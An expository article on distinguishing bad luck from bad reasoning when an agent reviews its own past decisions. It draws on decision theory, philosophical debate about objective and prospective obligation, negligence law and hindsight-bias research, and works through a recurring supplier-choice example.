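# Telling Bad Luck from Bad Reasoning When an Agent Reviews Its Own Decisions

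## Decisions, outcomes and luck

A good decision can turn out badly, and a bad one well, because an agent (the person or learning computer program making the choice) nearly always has to choose before it knows what will happen. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, therefore separates the outcome, which is what followed the choice, from decision quality, which is how good the choice was given what the agent knew and wanted at the time. An agent reviewing its own past choices has to make the same separation when it already knows the outcome. If it confuses the two, it may give up a sound method after bad luck or keep a poor one after good luck.

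The distinction dates back at least to the fifth century BC. In Herodotus's *Histories*, an adviser tells the Persian king Xerxes that a well-laid plan is no less good if chance defeats it, and that a poor planner who succeeds by luck has won only "a prize of chance" (1920 translation). The best-known early statement is in Arnauld and Nicole's *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, a French textbook of 1662 usually called the Port-Royal Logic. It lists judging "decisions by events" among the common fallacies. People who reason this way hold someone who chose prudently responsible for consequences that came from chance, other people's malice or something the person could not have foreseen. They infer, "Some people were not successful; therefore they were wrong." Arnauld and Nicole compare them to astrologers, who always find the position of the stars that produced an event once they know it has happened.

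*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with the Port-Royal passage in another translation: "Men desire to be fortunate as much as they desire to be wise". It then quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." Edwards saw every real decision as a bet, whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds. He called this "a very familiar elementary point", and lecturers still teach it as one. In *Fundamentals of Decision Theory*, slides for a university computer science course, Mausam tells students that a bad decision with a lucky result "is still a bad decision".

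The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), an official American guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, gives the same advice. It uses the poker term "resulting" for judging a play by whether it won. It describes the correct play as the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51 percent. This is slightly too simple, because the size of the stakes also matters. Suppose a player must pay 10 to stay in a hand, with 50 already in the pot, a 30 percent chance of winning it and no more betting to come. The player will probably lose but should still pay, because calling gains 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = 8 on average.

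Arnauld and Nicole's *Port-Royal Logic* closes with a chapter on future events, which argues that one must weigh a good or an evil together with the probability that it will happen. It describes a princess who heard that a falling roof had crushed some people, and who from then on refused to enter any house until someone had inspected its roof. She considered how bad the accident would be and ignored how rarely it happens. The chapter also works through a game in which ten players stake one crown each and a single winner takes everything. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, and is nine times as likely to lose as to win, so the expected gain equals the expected loss: 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

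### Expected value and the supplier example

The quantity in these sums is the expected value of a choice: the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers and economists often speak of expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the utility of an outcome measures how far the agent prefers it to the alternatives. In symbols, for a choice *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

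EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, information state) × value(*o*)

The running example is an agent that orders goods each week from one of two suppliers. Supplier A was on time in 80 of its last 100 deliveries, supplier B in 60 of its last 100. An on-time delivery is worth 100 to the agent and a late one is worth 0. If the agent estimates the odds from these records, the expected value of ordering from A is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and that of ordering from B is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. The agent orders from A, and the delivery is late.

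The probabilities in the formula depend on the agent's information state, which is everything the agent knew or had in front of it when it chose. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Abbas, Horvitz, Spetzler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ronald Howard, the engineer who coined the name "decision analysis", built this into his notation. Howard held that a probability reflects a person's state of knowledge and, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, he attached an ampersand to every probability to represent that person's information. For the agent with the two records, the probability that A will be on time is 0.8. For a dispatcher at A who knows that the van has broken down, it may be close to zero. Both can be right to hold their probabilities because they have different information.

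The figures 100 and 0 express the agent's values, meaning what it wants or counts as good rather than what it believes. (The "value" in "expected value" is a number that reflects these preferences.) Ranking the outcomes isn't enough, because an average only makes sense if the distances between the numbers mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains a way to measure these distances that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose a delivery could also come one day late. To find out how much the agent values that outcome, we can offer the agent a choice between a delivery that is certain to be one day late and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, then adjust the odds until it has no preference. If that happens when the gamble gives a three-quarters chance of an on-time delivery, a delivery one day late is worth 75 on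 the scale from 0 to 100.

Orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the greatest expected value, given the agent's own beliefs and preferences. It is a minimal account of rationality that does not assess whether those beliefs were reasonable, but a review of past choices must. If an agent ignored the two records and somehow believed B to be on time 95 times in 100, picking B would be consistent with that belief but a bad choice given the evidence the agent had. Decision quality therefore includes how well the agent estimates the odds from the evidence, as well as how well it chooses given those odds.

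A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. Here it might be "order from whichever supplier has the better record over its last 100 deliveries". The term has the same meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A decision is one application of a policy, and a policy can be sound even if many of the decisions it produces turn out badly.

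Luck is the part of an outcome that comes from chance events the agent did not control and could not foresee. In the supplier example, it is the actual result minus the expected result, which is 80 for supplier A. An on-time delivery from A gives 100, so luck is +20. A late one gives 0, so luck is −80. A delivers on time in 80% of weeks, so luck averages out over many weeks (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0).

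That sum is correct only if A's true on-time rate matches the record. If A is actually on time only 70 percent of the time, the agent will fall short of its expectation by an average of 10 a week, and what looks like persistent bad luck will be the result of a mistaken belief. A disappointing outcome is also not bad luck if the agent controlled its cause, for example if A was late because the agent had sent it the wrong address.

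### The four cases

A good or bad decision can have a good or bad outcome, which gives four cases. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain*, a teaching aid, gives everyday examples of the two troublesome ones. A person applies for an attractive job and does not get it (a good decision with a bad outcome), and another goes a year without car insurance and has no accident (a bad decision with a good outcome). In the other two cases, the applicant gets the job and the uninsured driver has an accident. For each case, the table adds the corresponding week from the supplier example and the percentage of weeks in which an agent that always made that choice would see that result.

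| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Applying for the job and getting it. Picking A, which is on time (80%). | Applying for the job and not getting it. Picking A, which is late (20%). |
| **Bad decision** | Driving uninsured for a year without an accident. Picking B, which is on time (60%). | Driving uninsured and having to pay for a crash. Picking B, which is late (40%). |

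An agent that always picks B gets a good result in most weeks. If it graded its choices by their results alone, it would conclude that it usually chooses well, although it makes the worse choice every time. Comparing both suppliers' results for a single week would show A doing better less than a third of the time, assuming that delays at one have nothing to do with delays at the other. The chance that A is on time and B is late is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent. In the remaining 56 percent of weeks, both are on time or both are late, so the choice makes no difference to the outcome.

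### Three ways a review goes wrong

A was a good choice, at 80 against 60. An agent that reviews the choice after the late delivery can still misjudge it in three ways.

The agent may misremember the odds. Knowing that A was late, it recalls A as an unreliable firm, on time perhaps 55 times in 100, and decides that B was the obvious choice. That conclusion follows from the remembered figure, since 55 is less than B's 60, but the agent has remembered A's figure wrongly. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was.

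An agent that consults the record avoids that mistake but may still show outcome bias, which is rating a decision by its result even when everything relevant to its quality is already known. For example, it may accept that A stood at 80 and B at 60 but mark the choice down because the goods came late. Looking up the old figures doesn't correct this bias, because the agent already had them right.

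The agent may also blame itself for not using facts it could not have had. Suppose A's van broke down on the morning of the delivery, days after the agent placed the order, and the agent later reproaches itself for not ordering from B. If the agent had known that A would be late, B would have been the right choice, since A was then worth 0 and B was worth 60. But it could not have known this when it ordered. Baron and Hershey hold that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, and that an outcome by itself cannot improve the decision that led to it "unless the decision maker is clairvoyant". A strike that A had announced on its website the week before would be different, because the agent could have looked.

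All three mistakes can lead an agent to judge its decision too kindly as well as too harshly. An agent that picked B and got its goods on time may remember B's record as better than it was, count the delivery as proof of good judgement, or take credit for B's new van, which it didn't know about. Baron and Hershey suggest that people who judge themselves by results may become smug when they succeed and blame themselves when they fail. This is conjecture, since they studied how people judge the decisions of others.

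### Four things a review may change

The agent might first revise its beliefs about the world. A's late delivery lowers its on-time record from 80 in 100 to 80 in 101, or about 79 percent, which is still well ahead of B's. How much the agent should learn from a result depends on how much it already knew. In an example from Baron and Hershey, someone who draws cards from a pack with an unknown share of red cards learns something about that share, but learns nothing by drawing from an ordinary pack and replacing each card, because the odds are already known.

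A review may also change the agent's trust in its own reasoning. Suppose the late delivery prompts the agent to check its work, and it finds that it misread A's record, which actually showed 58 on-time deliveries. Choosing A was then a poor decision, and would have been just as poor if the goods had arrived on time. The misreading, rather than the lateness, gives the agent reason to doubt other figures it read in the same way.

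The agent may need to change its policy even if it made no mistake under the old one. It might order three days earlier, or ask the chosen supplier about delays before confirming an order. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on its benefits and drawbacks over all future weeks, most of which will not resemble the week of the late delivery.

Baron and Hershey note that an observer cannot learn from an outcome what the decision maker wanted. Similarly, the fact that a delivery was late is no evidence of how much lateness matters, but the agent can learn this by living through the delay. It may discover that it had enough stock to manage, and that a late delivery is worth 70 to it and not 0. (Regret, which means both the gap between what an agent got and what another choice would have brought and the feeling that goes with it, may prompt such a discovery.) The expected value of A then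 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, and that of B 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, so A's lead shrinks from 20 to 6. If A's price is higher than B's by an amount worth 10 to the agent, A was the better buy under the old values but B is under the new ones, even though the agent's estimate of how often each supplier is on time has not changed.

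## Which information a decision should be judged on

The dispatcher knew about A's van and the agent had only the two records, so they would have ordered from different suppliers. A reviewer has to decide whose information to judge the choice by before scoring it.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about moral duty. Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, sets out three answers. On the Objective View, an agent ought to do what is in fact best. On the Subjective View, it ought to do what it believes is best. On the Prospective View, it ought to do what is probably best given the available evidence, though Zimmerman later refines this wording. He leaves open what makes an option good, so someone who cares only about punctual deliveries can use the same standards as someone who cares about rights or happiness.

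The facts, an agent's beliefs and its evidence can each favour a different choice. Zimmerman imagines a doctor, Jill, choosing a drug for a patient's skin complaint. One drug would in fact work best, Jill believes another would, and her evidence points to a third. In the supplier example, suppose A is late this week and B would have been on time. The facts then favour B, although the records favour A. The agent that ignored the records and trusted B would make the best choice by accident.

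Judging by belief alone is too lenient. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, objects that it would make any act right, however vile, if the agent thought it best. It would also give a conscientious person no reason to investigate their duty, since they would only need to consult their own opinion. The harder question is whether to judge by the evidence or by the facts.

### The drug and miners cases

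In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known argument against judging a decision by the facts. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes his case in full. Jill again has three drugs. She knows that one will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jackson thinks she clearly ought to prescribe the safe drug, although she knows that one of the others would do more good.

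Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) reproduces the numbers from Zimmerman's version of the case. In that version, the safe drug is certain to work partially, and each risky drug has an even chance of being the cure.

| Choice | What may happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The safe drug | Partial cure (40) | 40 |
| Either risky drug | Complete cure (50) or death (−100) | 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 |
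| No drug | The complaint becomes permanent (0) | 0 |

If Jill gambles and the patient recovers fully, a reviewer who judges by the facts has to say that she chose correctly. The same reviewer has to say that she chose wrongly if she prescribes the safe drug, and Jill could have predicted that verdict.

Parfit's unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) describes a rescue with the same structure. In the version that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss in *Ifs and Oughts*, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and only the lowest miner drowns. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, while blocking neither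 saves 9. The rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save one more life.

Both cases also show that an agent shouldn't always pick the option most likely to turn out best. The safe drug is the right choice even though it has no chance of being the best option and each risky drug has a 50 percent chance. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in a passage that Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, points out that the facts determine only a ranking of the options, which isn't enough to calculate an expected value. A driver who comes to a blind junction on a country road should slow down, even though there is very probably no car coming and speeding through is therefore very probably the best option. If the worst that could happen were a splash from a puddle, speeding through could be fine, even with the same odds and the same order of outcomes.

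### The case for judging by the facts

Objectivists, who hold that one ought to do what is in fact best, point to the way people give advice. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Judith Jarvis Thomson, who writes that when someone asks her for moral advice, her job is "to find out what is the case", not just to study what that person believes. Suppose the rescuers plan to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are tells them, "No, you ought to block this one." The adviser seems to contradict them. But if "ought" meant only "best on the rescuers' evidence", the rescuers would be right and the adviser would have nothing to correct.

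One possible answer is that the advice itself becomes part of the rescuers' evidence, and so changes what they ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane don't accept this. It would mean that the two parties never disagreed, since each was talking about a different body of evidence. It also fails if the rescuers distrust the adviser and learn nothing from being told. (Their own solution is a new account of how "if" and "ought" work, which they think neither side of the debate has got right.)

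The argument from advice has less force against a reviewer, because an adviser speaks while the rescuers can still move the sandbags, and a reviewer learns where the miners were too late to change the choice. Thomson's point is a good reason for the agent to look for better information before acting, but that is separate from how well it used the information it had.

Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* offers a qualified defence of objectivism that separates wrongness from blame. In his example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for a wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch will only turn on the light, but someone has connected it to a bomb, and twenty people die. Graham's objectivist says that Chen acted wrongly but is blameless, like someone who mistakenly takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom. Chen would even have deserved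 blame for refusing to flip the switch, because as far as she knew, she could have helped Gomez without sacrificing anything.

Critics object that a standard based on unknown facts cannot guide anyone. Graham replies that a person can take the values from an objective moral theory, apply a reasonable decision theory to them and act on the result. A selfish person who believed that only pleasure mattered could do the same with uncertain pleasures. An objectivist who does this can prescribe the safe drug, as Jackson recommends.

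The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call that prescription wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, considers an objectivist who says that Jill knowingly does wrong to avoid the risk of doing something much worse. The reviewer doesn't think Jackson's case strictly refutes this position, but finds it odd to imagine Jill thinking "I know this is wrong, but" as she hands over the harmless drug.

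A case in Zimmerman's 2007 paper is more useful for reviewing past choices, because the gamble succeeds. A doctor driving to a patient can take a road that needs 30 minutes or pick one of two others. One of those needs 25 minutes and the other two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which is which, so a random pick between them would take 72.5 minutes on average. The doctor tosses a coin, happens to get the fast road and arrives five minutes sooner than by the 30-minute road. Zimmerman says the patient, on finding out, could reasonably be very angry. A reviewer who judged the choice by how long each road actually took would not fault it, and the agent might toss the coin again next time.

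Zimmerman insists that a conscientious person cares about only one "ought". Mason thinks people use the word for different purposes, though she also defends the evidence-based standard as the best account of moral rightness. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she might say that the other drug would have been the right one, meaning that she has learned something for next time. Her patient could still say that she did the right thing.

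A reviewer can score the decision on the evidence, then use the other two standards, the facts and the agent's own beliefs, to locate an error. If the choice was best given the evidence but not given the facts, the agent lacked information. If it was best given the agent's beliefs but not given the evidence, the agent misread the evidence. If it wasn't best even given the agent's beliefs, the choice didn't follow from the agent's own estimates.

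### Actor, judge and joint information

To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer has to know what information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor information is known only to the person who decides, at the time of the decision. Judge information is known only to the person who evaluates the decision, at the time of the evaluation. Joint information is known to both. A fair score is based on all the actor and joint information and none of the judge information.

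Baron and Hershey mention in passing that the actor and the judge may be the same person at two different times. Actor information is then what the agent knew when it chose but no longer has. For example, A's manager may have phoned to promise the order priority, and the agent never wrote it down. The two suppliers' records, which are still on file, are joint information. The late delivery and the broken van are judge information.

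Reviewing its own decision gives an agent one advantage over judging a stranger's. Baron and Hershey point out that decision makers sometimes have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, and an agent reviewing itself at least has no second party to mislead it. But if it has forgotten the manager's call, nobody else can remind it why A looked like such a good choice. The judge information is also stored in the same memory as everything else, with nothing to mark it as new. A dated note written before the order goes out helps with both problems, because it turns actor information into joint information and shows what the agent knew at the time.

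### Information the agent could have sought

So far, "the evidence" has meant the information the agent already had, but an agent can often pay to get more. Suppose strikes stop A completely in 5 percent of weeks, account for some of the late deliveries in its record, and don't affect B. Before ordering, the agent can pay 1 to find out whether A is on strike.

Without the check, ordering from A is worth 80, as before. With it, the agent can switch to B in strike weeks and get 60 on average instead of 0. That adds 0.05 × 60 = 3, for a total of 83, or 82 after paying for the check. Decision analysts call the 3 the value of the information, and it is the most the agent should pay for the check. At a cost of 1, the check is worthwhile if strikes happen in more than one week in 60.

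Not checking was therefore a mistake in every week. This is easy to miss because in the 95 percent of weeks without a strike, the agent that skipped the check finishes 1 ahead of the agent that made it. In the other 5 percent, it finishes 59 behind on average. Baron and Hershey observe that the argument for gathering more information is equally true whether the outcome is good or bad, but that a bad outcome may make it more noticeable. If the check had cost 5, skipping it would have been correct, even in a week with a strike.

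Information that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing. In one experiment, Baron and Hershey described a test for a foot infection so inaccurate that the physician ought to treat the patient whatever the result. Ordering such a test is a poor decision even if the patient recovers. Similarly, the agent shouldn't pay to learn whether A's on-time rate is 78 or 82 percent, because it would order from A either way.

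An agent that failed to check and then ordered from A has made two choices. In *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*, Smith argues for judging them separately. She describes a physician's assistant who is sure he remembers how to give a migraine drug and doesn't read the label. He injects it wrongly and the patient loses an arm. Injecting it was itself a mistake, because he could still have stopped to read the label. In another case, a gunman gives Linda one minute to work out which of two guns is loaded. She must then fire one at a student, or the gunman will kill everyone in the room. Flustered, she doesn't inspect them. When the minute is up, she picks the type she knows is slightly more likely to misfire. She ought to have used the minute, but Smith holds that her final choice was the best available given what she believed by then.

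Judging the later choice by what the agent should have known can lead to absurd results. Smith imagines a medic on a space station who neglected to find out which antibiotic works best in zero gravity, and so didn't pack it. If he had to treat the crew as he would have after proper research, he would need a drug he doesn't have. Zimmerman agrees in his 2007 paper that a driver who should have found out where the roadworks were, but no longer can, should still take the safe road.

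In the supplier example, skipping the check was a mistake that cost the agent 2 on average, but ordering from A without it was still correct, at 80 against 60 for B. An agent that doesn't separate these two decisions may conclude after a strike that it should have ordered from B. If it then switches to B for good, it loses 20 a week to correct a mistake that was costing it 2.

### Poor use of information and limited time

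The agent might also have already known about the strike and failed to use that knowledge. Smith distinguishes investigation, which is getting information by looking things up or asking people, from deliberation, which is working with what one already knows. An agent that failed at deliberation needs to think differently, and more facts may not help. The verdict on the late delivery can therefore depend on whether the agent already knew about the strike or would have had to find out.

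| Where the fact was | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's hands | The agent had read A's strike notice and ordered from A anyway | The order was a mistake, with A worth 0 and B worth 60 |
| Within reach, at a price | A check costing 1 would have revealed the strike | Skipping the check was a mistake, but the order was sound |
| Out of reach | A's van broke down after the order went out | No mistake |

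If the first row were applied too strictly, though, every agent would fail it. Smith points out that the arithmetic people already accept implies countless truths they have never worked out. Similarly, no real agent draws every useful conclusion from its files, as a perfect reasoner would. Mason rejects full rationality as a standard because it demands too much, and because fully rational agents would never get into many of the situations that real ones face. She asks instead what a reasonable agent would have believed, meaning one that is good enough at estimating probabilities and recognising what matters.

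What counts as good enough depends on the time available. Smith says that someone rescuing a toddler from a flooded storm drain should use a quick, rough estimate of how fast the water is moving, even if a slower method would be more accurate. Thinking takes time, just as the strike check does, and is worth continuing only while it is expected to improve the choice by more than the delay harms it. An agent can't calculate this exactly every time, since the calculation would also take time. It is more realistic for the agent to review its habits, such as how long it usually spends on orders of a given size.

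In her 2011 paper, Smith uses a case of this kind against Zimmerman. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. If he does nothing, the patient might lose the use of a foot. Treatment might lead to the loss of the use of a hand, which is much worse. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, because he can't tell how great the risk to the hands is. If so, Harry knowingly does something the Prospective View counts as wrong, and Zimmerman's own argument against the Objective View also works against the Prospective View.

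According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman responded by separating the evidence an agent has from the evidence it has used, and by counting only the justified estimates the agent has formed. The reviewer finds an awkward consequence. Suppose an agent in a hurry settles on the cautious option, then gets an extra moment, works out the odds from facts it already had, and sees that the bolder option is better. Most people would say the agent had discovered a mistake, but on Zimmerman's revised view, the first judgement was correct and the agent's obligation then changed.

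The score for a decision should depend on whether the agent had time to think further. If it had to act at once, the cautious choice was sound. If it had a minute to spare and a little arithmetic would probably have improved the choice, skipping the arithmetic was a mistake, just like skipping the strike check.

### Judging the act or the policy

A reviewer can score a single act on what the agent knew when it acted, or score the policy behind it on what the agent knew before any of the evidence came in. Usually the results agree. The expected value of a policy is

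EV(policy) = Σ P(*e*) × EV(the act the policy prescribes after *e* | *e*)

where *e* stands for each piece of evidence that might arrive. The supplier agent's policy is to check, then order from A unless there is a strike. Before the cost of the check, it is worth 0.95 × 84.2 + 0.05 × 60, or about 83 (A is on time in 84.2 percent of weeks without a strike). What the agent does in strike weeks has no effect on what it gets in the others, so it can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each piece of evidence separately.

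In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, the better choice depends on which information the decision is judged on. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the rules and asks for the money. Judged on what the agent now knows, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. Judged before the toss, and treating the predictor as infallible, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and refusing is worth 0.

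People who would refuse say that the coin didn't land heads, so handing over 100 now cannot bring in the 10,000. People who would pay say that agents like them do better on average over many such offers. Each side can accept the other's claim, and both can agree that an agent able to commit to paying before the toss should do so. They disagree about whether an agent that never had that chance should act as if it had committed. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a policy from the standpoint before the toss and so recommends paying.

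When others decide how to treat an agent by predicting what it will do, a reviewer should score the agent's policy as well as the act. This can happen in ordinary business. For example, a supplier may deliver on credit only to customers it expects to pay. Leaving aside the law and future orders, a customer that already has the goods gains nothing by paying, but a customer with a policy of not paying would never have received them. An agent that reviews only the last step would score every such payment as a loss. In other cases, it is enough to judge the act on the information the agent had at the time.

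### How courts draw the line

Courts nearly always judge decisions after something has gone wrong. In negligence, the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, common-law courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. Vaughan v Menlove, an English case of 1837, shows why they don't judge by the defendant's own beliefs. Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him several times that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man.

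The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947, in United States v. Carroll Towing. Skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. For the strike check, the burden is 1 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 60 = 3, so skipping it is negligent by Hand's test. Courts apply similar reasoning to information that a defendant could have sought. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a gale. The tugs would have received weather warnings if they had had working radios, and Hand's court held their owners responsible for not providing them, although few others in the trade did.

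In negligence law, the outcome still matters as well as the decision. A careless act that harms nobody normally leads to no claim, so luck affects who pays (philosophers discuss this as moral luck). Jurors also know about the harm when they decide whether the defendant should have foreseen it.

Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that company directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless shareholders overturn that presumption, a court won't second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. One reason for the rule is that shareholders generally want directors to take risks that are worthwhile on average, and directors who had to pay for every failure would avoid those risks.

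The rule does not protect directors who fail to inform themselves. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had met for about two hours, heard a 20-minute presentation and seen no study of what the company was worth. The price they accepted was well above the shares' market price, but this did not make up for their lack of preparation. Gross negligence is a more lenient standard than Hand's test, so a director who skipped a check worth 2 on average would probably keep the rule's protection.

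## Recovering what was known at the time, despite hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes it hard for an agent to recover what it knew when it made a decision, because knowing the outcome changes how the earlier evidence looks.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first controlled experiments on the bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three of them. In Experiment 1, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. All the students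 then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. These are the average estimates for the war from the English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Estimate from students told no outcome | Estimate from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
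| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimates in the middle column add up to about 100 percent, as they should. Those in the right-hand column come from four separate groups and add up to 171 percent, so they can't all be correct readings of the same passage.

Fischhoff made this comparison for 24 reported outcomes. The estimate rose every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds (the average multiplier was 1.96), and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

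In the supplier example, A had a 20 percent chance of being late, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. If the late delivery multiplies those odds by 1.96, the agent will look back on a 33 percent chance of lateness, and A will seem to have been worth 67 rather than 80. That is still better than B's 60. With the largest multiplier Fischhoff found, 3.5, A would seem to have been worth only 53, and a sound choice would look like a mistake. The verdict changes at a multiplier of about 2.7. (Fischhoff's students were judging wars and patients, so the figures for deliveries are only an illustration.)

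Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the war passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those told no outcome. An agent that rereads its files after a late delivery may likewise single out one note about a driver shortage at A, even though twenty other notes pointed the other way.

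In Experiment 2, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high on average. In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know what had happened, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

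A study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth comes closest to an agent reviewing itself. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

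This made them look like better forecasters than they were. Many events they had called very unlikely happened, but they remembered almost no such cases. Fischhoff argues that an agent with this kind of memory tests its own beliefs too weakly and finds little reason to change them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, describes this as a form of overconfidence, because people who see no surprises in the past are unprepared for future ones.

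### How large the effect is

Later research suggests that the average effect is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they call small. Squared, this means that knowing the outcome accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in people's judgements. The effect was unusually large in studies that used almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, reports that a second meta-analysis, from 2004, found an effect between small and medium, and adds that even a small shift can reverse a verdict that depends on whether a probability crosses a threshold.

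FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated Experiment 2 in 2021 with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. They also replicated a related 1977 experiment, using 608 people, and found a difference of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

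Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto, which also looked at symptoms of depression and reports its main result in almost the same words. The two papers may describe the same data, in which case there is one success and one failure.

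Hindsight bias varies so much that a reviewer can't correct for it by taking ten points off every remembered probability. The reviewer needs independent evidence of what the agent thought at the time.

### Three components and their causes

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event was bound to occur ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen").

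An agent whose goods came late might remember giving A a 65 percent chance of being on time when it had said 80 (memory distortion). It might decide that a firm with such old vans was certain to deliver late (inevitability), or feel that it had sensed trouble all along (foreseeability). Looking up the figure of 80 corrects the memory, but the agent could still believe that the delay was inevitable or foreseeable.

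Roese and Vohs trace memory distortion mainly to how memory takes in new information. Learning an outcome strengthens memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. The sense that the outcome was inevitable comes mainly from explaining it, and better explanations produce a stronger bias. Even a surprising result can seem inevitable once someone finds a satisfying cause. People can see beforehand that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but afterward they have only one outcome to explain and tend to settle on the first cause that fits.

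Foreseeability depends more on feelings and motives. When an explanation comes easily, people mistake that ease for a sign that the event was predictable. They also like to see the world as orderly and themselves as competent. In several studies, people whose own decisions went badly showed less hindsight bias, since "I could never have seen it coming" is a good excuse. Bystanders don't need that excuse, and after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

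Gordon concludes that people are more prone to judge others unfairly and take too much credit for their own successes than to blame themselves unfairly for failures. An agent should therefore check its successes too, even though a good result gives it no obvious reason to look up the record.

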